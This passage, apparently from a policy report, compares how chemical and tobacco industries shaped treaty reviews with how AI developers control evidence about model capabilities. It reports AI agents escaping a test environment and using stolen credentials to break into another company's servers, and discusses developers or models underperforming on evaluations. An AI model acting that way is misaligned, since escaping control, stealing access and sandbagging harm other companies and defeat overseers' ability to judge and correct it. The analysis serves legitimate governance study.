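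The declarations make it harder for a committee member to hide a paying client, but some of the most important influences on these treaties came from people outside the committees. A consultancy with chemical companies among its clients wrote the European Union's draft on PFOA exemptions. Evgeny Kovalevskiy, who had testified for Brazil's asbestos industry, attended the 2013 Rotterdam COP in the Russian delegation, whose members did not have to make such a declaration. A committee member who owns no shares and has no clients may also face pressure from their employer if it is a government that exports the chemical under review, and a financial declaration would reveal little about this.

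### IARC's separate role for conflicted experts

IARC separates the experts who judge a substance from those who only supply information about it. Members of a monograph working group write the assessment and classify the substance, and they may not have a relevant conflict of interest. An expert who has such a conflict but whose knowledge the group needs can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion but do not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the classification. Observers, including those from companies, may speak only when the chair allows it.

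IARC's rule applies to every industry. The WHO inquiry had proposed a narrower one, which would have kept people recently employed by the tobacco industry from voting on second-hand smoke. David Bernstein, whose research the asbestos industry funded, was a full member of the panel that Canada's health department convened. Under IARC's rule, he could have explained his rat experiments to a working group but could not have helped decide whether chrysotile causes cancer.

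The rule has two weaknesses. It covers the monographs but did not stop IARC from choosing Kovalevskiy as a partner in its study of Russian asbestos miners. IARC also bases its classifications on publicly available studies, which anyone can check, so a company can keep an unfavourable result out of the assessment by never publishing it, as DuPont and 3M did with some of their early findings on PFAS.

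### The UN chemicals panel

In 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, comparable to the one that assesses climate research. The panel would assess evidence for governments but could not list or ban anything. Its rules on conflicts of interest matter because producers privately hold much of the safety data on chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

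In November 2023, shortly before governments met to work on the panel's design, 35 scientists warned that the chemical industry would try to influence it. Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023) summarises their paper, whose lead author was Andreas Schäffer of RWTH Aachen University. The scientists pointed out that fossil fuel representatives had co-written major climate reports, and that plastics and petrochemical companies had actively participated in the first round of plastics treaty talks. They asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules, regular audits of the panel's work and as much transparency as possible. They also wanted the panel to distinguish financial or political conflicts from legitimate interests and biases, since every expert has opinions.

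Governments established the panel in June 2025 but did not adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. They forwarded a draft to its first plenary meeting, with several passages still in dispute. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) sets out which of them the environmental network wanted to keep or remove:

- One passage would have the panel consider an expert's ties over the past four years. If it looked only at current ties, a consultant could end a contract shortly before the appointment and have nothing to report.
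- Another would require experts to disclose a conflict "only if significant and relevant". IPEN objected that a committee should judge relevance, because otherwise the experts would be judging themselves.
- A separate draft, on how the panel prepares its reports, contains procedures for protecting commercially sensitive information. IPEN wanted these removed or cut back to a statement that health and safety information can never be confidential. Companies might submit more data if they could keep some of it secret, but outside scientists could not then check the panel's reasoning.

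IPEN also supported a rule that private donations could not exceed public contributions in any two-year period. Private sources could still provide up to half of the panel's money, although donors may not attach conditions.

The plenary met in Geneva in February 2026 and could not agree on its rules of procedure. By the last day members had settled 12 of the 50 rules, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). They never formally adopted an agenda, so they could not take up the conflict-of-interest policy. This procedural deadlock was enough to stop the panel's work, without anyone needing to raise doubts about the science. It arose partly from a dispute over a seat on the panel's bureau, in which Russia opposed any vote that its candidate might lose.

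Representatives of 90 member governments and the European Union continued the talks in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* announced that an online session on the results would be held on 14 December, ahead of a resumed plenary. In early December 2026 the panel therefore still had no conflict-of-interest policy in force. Governments have agreed that the plenary will decide matters of substance by consensus. If the policy counts as a matter of substance, a single government could block rules designed to keep its industry's experts off the panel.

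### The case against exclusion

Excluding companies can deprive a review of people who know the subject best, such as the industry engineers on the Montreal Protocol's technology panel. A chemicals panel without industry members might not know which substitutes work or which safety studies to ask for.

But a company can supply information without having a seat. Shortly after the tobacco inquiry, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a scientific committee on tobacco product regulation and invited selected companies to explain how they were modifying their products. WHO reported that two companies presented their views to the committee in early 2001. Industry employees who do have seats may not reveal what their employers know. A legal duty to hand over studies would do more to bring out that information, and it would apply to companies with or without a seat.

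Exclusion can also be unfair to people who share the industry's views without taking its money. The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates, which says it is unfunded and has no industry ties, complained that officials were misusing Article 5.3 to keep out independent consumer groups. Indian farmers' representatives called growers the victims of decisions "taken without their voice". The farmers do have a financial interest, but the treaty may also deprive them of a living. The WHO inquiry never settled on a definition of the tobacco industry. It found the boundary hard to draw because cigarette companies also owned food businesses and worked through trade groups and charities.

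Accusations based on company files can be unfair too. In 2001 WHO published documents suggesting that tobacco companies had used the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body funded partly by food and drink companies, to undermine its policies. The documents recorded a $40,000 payment from a Philip Morris executive in 1993, and a representative of R.J. Reynolds had joined one of the institute's scientific committees in 1988. The institute replied that the memos reflected what Philip Morris wanted, not what the institute did, and that "If Philip Morris attempted to influence ILSI, the attempt failed", according to *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001), a news report in the *BMJ*. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the memos, but it doesn't explain the payment. A rule based on payments and employment is easier to apply fairly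 than one based on whose arguments an organisation repeats, because the accused can produce accounts and contracts.

The most difficult objection is that the products differ. Cigarettes have no safe use, so a government loses little by refusing to negotiate with the companies about their use. Many chemicals have large benefits, and a treaty may need to allow some uses while ending others. Gilmore and colleagues reject this distinction. They argue that the conflict is between a company's duty to make profits and a government's duty to the public, and that the product determines only how much harm follows if nobody addresses that conflict. In their view, no affected industry should help make policy, though governments may need to consult it when carrying the policy out.

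A PFAS producer has the same kind of motive as a cigarette company, but how much expertise a treaty committee loses by excluding producers depends on what it has to decide. Independent toxicologists can determine whether PFOA damages the immune system if they have the producers' data. A committee deciding whether a chip factory can run without PFOA needs people who know the machines, and most of them work for companies that will gain or lose from the answer.

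## Who holds the evidence about AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026

A scientist who doubts a chemical company's study can usually buy the chemical and repeat the experiment. Nobody outside an AI company can do that with a model it has not released, because the company controls every copy. Even after a release, outsiders can see how the model behaves but not how the company trained it or what its own staff do with it. A committee that reviewed AI capabilities for a treaty would therefore have to get more of its evidence from developers than a chemicals committee has to get from producers.

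Capability evidence is the test results, internal records and usage data that show what an AI model can do. AI companies never release some of it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Users could report the threats, but only Microsoft knew which technical and management choices had led to them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft fixed the faults and never published a report on the incident.

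### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who can produce it | What outsiders can check without the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks (standard tests) | Anyone who can use the model | The released model's score, but not the scores of versions tested privately |
| The developer's own tests | The developer | Whether similar tests on the released model give similar results |
| Tests by outside evaluators under contract | The evaluator, on terms the developer accepts | Only what the evaluator may publish |
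| Results on unreleased models | The developer and anyone it admits | Almost nothing |
| Internal usage records | The developer | Almost nothing |

Outsiders have learned a good deal from released models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI systems, tests public models on skills that matter for AI research and development (R&D). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are also getting harder to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) describes a separate test by the research organisation Epoch AI. The early results pointed to "no". Researchers can do such work with an ordinary customer account unless the developer closes it. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, researchers can keep testing their own copy whatever the developer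 later decides.

Governments also test AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute began evaluating advanced models in November 2023. Its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of results.

Leaving out unreleased models can change conclusions about how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses whether models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are improving faster than they used to. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz considers that argument untenable given results from Anthropic's internal models. The most recent of those results raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

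Internal usage records can show what no benchmark does, such as whether a company's researchers get more done with AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its staff use coding agents, how researchers divide their time, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. OpenAI chose these measures and did the counting itself.

### Choosing the tests and the scores

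Developers have no results to disclose for tests they have not run. In the safety report on its Grok 4 model, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, stated that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, citing strong international controls on the spread of weapons and a generally low risk of misuse. Those controls are a fair reason to worry less about the risk, but they don't show what Grok 4 can do in these areas. A committee that wanted to list such a capability would have no test results from xAI to review.

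Developers also decide which dangers to look for. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas where the company had determined severe risk was most likely: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google published the framework in May 2024 and had revised it twice by September 2025. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but the company can add or drop areas on its own authority.

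The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every test is fair. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and random error moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. In practice the versions differ, so the winner may be better than the rest, but part of its lead will still be luck.

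The private tests also had an innocent use. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the site's visitors enjoy trying models before anyone else, though the scale of the testing came as a surprise. Meta's choice of which version to submit is harder to excuse. Hiscott (2025) writes in *Smokescreen* that reports at the time suggested Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

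Meta wanted its model to look strong, but a company facing a treaty listing would want its model to look weak, and it could use the same privileges equally well for that purpose. In the example, the lowest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too low, and a developer could submit that score as evidence that its model did not meet the criteria.

### How hard the tester tries

A model's score depends on how much help it gets. Testers can give it better instructions, software tools, extra training on similar problems, more computing time or more attempts. They call this elicitation, and a low score may mean only that they did little of it.

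The number of attempts a tester allows can by itself reverse a finding. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will record a failure 95% of the time, while a tester who allows 50 will see at least one success about 92% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for a danger such as breaking into a computer system, where an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked. Both figures are accurate, so a committee would need to know how many attempts a result was based on before using it.

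Thorough elicitation is expensive, so outsiders are at a disadvantage even when they can use a model freely. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. An outside test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. A model may also underperform on a test without being told to, so even an honest developer could report a score that is too low.

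### What developers publish, and when

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies promised to publish safety reports on their most powerful new models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Kahn and Nolan write in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the report weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

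Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". Labelling the model a preview let Google postpone this evidence, even though the public could already use the model and was exposed to its risks.

Google's reporting has since become much fuller. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on elicitation and independent testing. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company in October 2026, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

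Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

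The two statements can both be true. AI might speed up coding a great deal while slower steps, such as long training runs, hold back the whole process. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them, and people speak more loosely in interviews than they write in safety reports. But each statement suited its audience, since a finding of no acceleration is reassuring in a document about the risk of losing control of AI, and a claim of self-improvement makes a laboratory look ahead of its rivals. Outsiders have only the two statements, while Google has the internal records that would show how much AI had sped up its research.

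### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Several AI developers have policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises to assess risks more closely or add safeguards. These thresholds resemble a treaty's listing criteria, except that the company writes them, gathers the evidence and decides whether they have been met.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. According to its September 2026 system card, Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns help with non-novel weapons. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, agreed with the Mythos judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would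 give warning of a sudden jump in ability. His agreement is useful support but not an independent finding, because outside commentators have to start from the results a company chooses to publish.

METR has checked some of Anthropic's other judgements with more access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

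METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because by then its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report. METR noted in an updated version of the review that the report also relied heavily on test suites and monitoring that Anthropic had not made public. An ordinary reader could have spotted few of these problems.

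In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and judged that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

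The public wording contained nothing false, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt, so a reader would have come away more confident than the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When the evidence is this close, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, which a company can also decide under its own policy.

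How OpenAI organises its risk assessment is also in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in other teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the company's reply that it had not disbanded the team and that the people leading work on cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety. A dedicated team might find it easier to deliver bad news than specialists spread among product groups, but in both accounts the assessors work for the company that sells the models.

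### What outside evaluators may say

An evaluator working inside a company can see far more than the public can, but usually must accept limits on what it publishes. METR's agreements with Anthropic changed considerably within about a year.

Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public would not. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A year later, Anthropic still had the right to veto another METR review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This gives readers some reassurance, but they would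 not have seen the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also says that the company withholds some information because it could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

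METR published its first results under the new arrangement three weeks later. It had seen data on training and computing power, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, and had interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

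According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

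Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could spread the acceleration METR was measuring. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors would give the same reason. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists, who could not see it, might have interpreted it differently.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts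 that some secrecy is unavoidable, and METR itself had withheld the prompts and code behind an investigation it published that August.

That investigation concerned OpenAI, and a dispute followed over what employees may tell an evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

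*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what the three had disclosed.

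Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. An employer can have good reason to dismiss people who leak secrets, even to an evaluator it has invited in. But evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and the three researchers feared that the company's statements about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. Employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible.

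### Unwelcome results and justified secrecy

Developers sometimes publish evidence that could hurt them. The Grok 4 report included no nuclear tests, but it stated that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and called this the area of highest concern. A company trying to hide danger would be unlikely to volunteer that. However, customers will pay for expert-level biology, and in 2025 developers faced no threat of a treaty restricting it.

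OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence of candour, because no customer wants agents that steal credentials. The story might have come out anyway, since the victim was another company, but OpenAI did not have to invite an outside investigator who would publish a detailed report. Anthropic likewise let METR announce that the company might have misjudged its own threshold. These episodes are evidence against a policy of concealing every unwelcome result. DuPont came closer to such a policy in its treatment of its early findings on PFOA.

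Secrecy can also protect the public. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team. On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

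Publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help criminals, whereas DuPont could have published its records of birth defects without endangering anyone. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories or one country.

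A review committee would still have a problem with findings like these. Evidence that a model can break widely used codes is close to the best possible evidence for listing a capability, but it is also what a developer has most reason to keep secret. An outsider who sees neither the findings nor the safeguards cannot tell whether the restrictions cover only what would help an attacker or much more.

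### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities released the newest independent scores of AI developers' openness in December 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, lower than in the previous edition. IBM came first, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last.

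The fall probably overstates how much companies changed. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored some companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, which is easier to establish than whether the disclosure is accurate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which reports the scores, discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finished scoring by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

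Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent but less independent, because large technology companies founded the organisation. It tracks what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release and finds uneven progress. It also warns that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, developers increasingly share information privately. A national regulator may learn more this way than from a public report, but members of an international review committee would see none of the information unless the developer or the regulator agreed to share it.

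## Whether AI developers resemble the earlier industries

AI developers can withhold evidence about their models, as DuPont and 3M withheld evidence about PFAS. Researchers disagree about whether the developers have similar reasons to. The disagreement grew out of a 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill aimed at future dangers from the most advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of the mass casualties the bill's supporters feared. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

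### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same month, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), arguing that if governments adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

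They wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of misuse. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about what AI will be able to do could then still agree on how to respond if a given development occurs. The listing criteria of an AI treaty would serve much the same purpose.

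Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to get. They called the statement's milestones "unworkably vague". One milestone was a classification of AI risks, though other researchers had already published one. They worried that companies could use such open-ended goals to stall.

They mainly argued that the existing evidence is skewed. Until about 2020, developers commonly published the code and methods behind their best systems, but they have since been more selective. Some harms are also hard to measure. A developer can easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still describe that group in subtly different terms from others. Many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability, so a company's safety scores could improve just because its model became more capable.

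A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Even if each launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 39%.

Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. They print three anonymous quotations and ask readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter. The quotations sound alike, but readers can't tell from this which of the speakers were sincere.

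Casper and colleagues also accused five of the seventeen researchers of hiding company ties. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI and data companies, but the statement listed only their universities and research institutes. In October 2024 the group added a note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The omission was a real fault in a document meant to influence legislation. But Casper and colleagues do not show that any company requested, paid for or edited the statement. A vice president's job at Meta is also much easier to discover than CORESTA's secret contract with Gaston Vettorazzi.

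The seventeen original authors and three new ones published a fuller version of their argument in July 2025. It listed company ties for at least eight authors, including three of the five whom Casper and colleagues had named. This largely corrected the omission, although it did not answer the charge directly. They also acknowledged that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to play up uncertainty and that others had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, and they cited Casper and colleagues' paper.

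The group no longer demanded a high evidentiary standard. It now argued that governments should act even when evidence is thin, because policy can produce more of it. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release, track harms afterwards, and require large developers to disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to officials. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who try in good faith to break a model's safeguards, since many developers' terms of service forbid this.

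Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a similar case a month earlier in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested. They accept prediction as evidence, noting that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. They also retell the history of tobacco and conclude that outsiders must verify what companies disclose, but they say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

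By then, the two sides' positions had become similar. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report on its risks. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

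One disagreement was about rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The 2024 statement objected that no solid evidence supported the amounts chosen in American and European rules, and asked for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues answered that if the rule only requires registration, a badly chosen amount makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Their argument is convincing for registration, but less so for a treaty listing that would stop a company from selling its model.

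### Private data, research money and calls for proof

AI developers most resemble the earlier industries in their control of evidence. They hold most of the data on their unreleased models and judge for themselves whether those models have crossed the companies' own danger thresholds. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed American AI rules, describes a related risk called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information. Regulators who depend on developers to explain their models face this risk even if every document is accurate.

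Technology companies also pay for much of the research. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. These figures show how common such ties are but are weak evidence of influence, because a single old award counts as much as a current salary. Hiscott also reports that papers written entirely by industry authors are about 73% more likely to be highly cited than purely academic ones. The companies' computing power may explain part of that advantage.

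Hiscott relies on studies of other industries for evidence that funding changes results. Neither Hiscott nor Casper and colleagues offer a count for AI research like the one Barnes and Bero made of passive smoking reviews. Without one, it is hard to tell whether industry funding changes the results of AI research or is just common.

Calls to wait for proof are common in the histories of both AI and the earlier industries, but they came from different people. Cigarette and asbestos companies organised such calls themselves. For AI, Casper and colleagues mainly quote politicians and academics, along with Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado argued that governments should leave existing rules in place until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. An investor in technology companies has an interest in light regulation, but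 that interest is weaker evidence of a campaign than instructions or payments from a developer would be.

### Companies that advertise power and warn of danger

Unlike cigarette companies, which did not advertise their product's effect on the lungs, AI developers advertise what their models can do, because customers and investors pay for ability. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, argues that developers must stress how much AI will transform the world to raise capital, but the more people believe them, the less sensible it seems to leave AI in private hands. In Mulgan's view, the companies respond with distractions such as university ethics centres, which absorb talented people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. Such distractions would delay regulation without the companies having to deny anything about their products.

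Several developers also ask for regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks, aid biological weapons development, escape control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed a law that would include outside audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on using AI to build its successors.

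AI developers' requests for regulation are very different from the tobacco companies' behaviour, but DuPont also came to support a treaty on CFCs when it expected stricter rules at home. Judging a company's request therefore requires knowing which rules it wants and what it would face otherwise. Developers' lobbying also matters. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports a complaint by the advocacy group Public Citizen that the industry was warning of AI cyberattacks after blocking regulation.

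Outsiders and rival companies can test released models, so a developer would find it difficult to deny a capability for long. A competitor may be glad to reveal a weakness in another company's product. Rivals might not act as a check in a treaty review, however, because listing a capability would affect every company whose models had it, giving them all an interest in playing it down.

Much of the uncertainty about AI is also real. By the 1960s scientists had counted deaths among smokers, but there is no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe because none has happened. The closest precedent is the early dispute over CFCs, when nobody could yet measure any loss of ozone. An AI company could exaggerate these real doubts without inventing new ones.

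### Ability, danger and safeguards

A developer that opposed a listing could dispute whether its model has an ability, whether the ability is dangerous, or whether its safeguards contain the danger. It would have different reasons to create doubt about each.

Developers currently have little reason to deny abilities that customers want, such as writing software or answering questions about biology. They have more reason to play down abilities that nobody buys openly, such as helping to make a weapon or evading human control. If a listing restricted sales of any model above a certain score, a developer would also want its commercially useful models to score just below that limit, but it would still have to persuade customers that they were excellent. A committee could compare the company's advertisements with its submission and ask it to explain any large gap between them.

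Companies have more room to raise doubts about danger. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The danger of this ability depended on whether someone could make the attack work with less computing power. Honest experts could disagree about that for years, and a company facing a listing could use their disagreement to argue for delay.

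The idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines, could serve the same purpose. The seventeen researchers recommended measuring it, and a regulator needs to know whether a model makes an attack easier. But measuring it may require experiments on how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and existing tools keep changing. If the comparison included AI models already on sale, each new model might add only a little risk while the total grew a great deal. A company could also ask for another comparison after every release.

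Safeguards create a different incentive, because the developer wants to remove doubt about them. It can advertise a powerful model, admit that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, and keep selling it by assuring regulators that the safeguards work. Defenders of chrysotile asbestos similarly argued that factories could use it safely. Outsiders can try to break the safeguards on a released model if the developer lets them, but they cannot inspect the developer's internal monitoring.

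The burden of proof would strongly affect a developer's incentive to share data about its safeguards. If a treaty listed a capability regardless of safeguards, the developer would have to show that its safeguards worked to win an exemption. But if critics had to prove that the safeguards failed, the developer would benefit from keeping the data private.

Restrictions on sales of AI models have a precedent. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. A listing that cost the company a tenth of that would take away about $540 million a month, so even a short delay would be valuable. Most of the developers' disclosures came when admitting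 to a powerful capability did not threaten their sales, so their past candour is only a partial guide to how they would behave in a listing review.

There are exceptions. Kahn reports that OpenAI judged its unreleased Astra model to pose "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. It had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. The company acknowledged its models' capabilities and the danger they posed, and accepted delays to its training, although it kept control over when training would resume.

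### The suspicion that companies exaggerate

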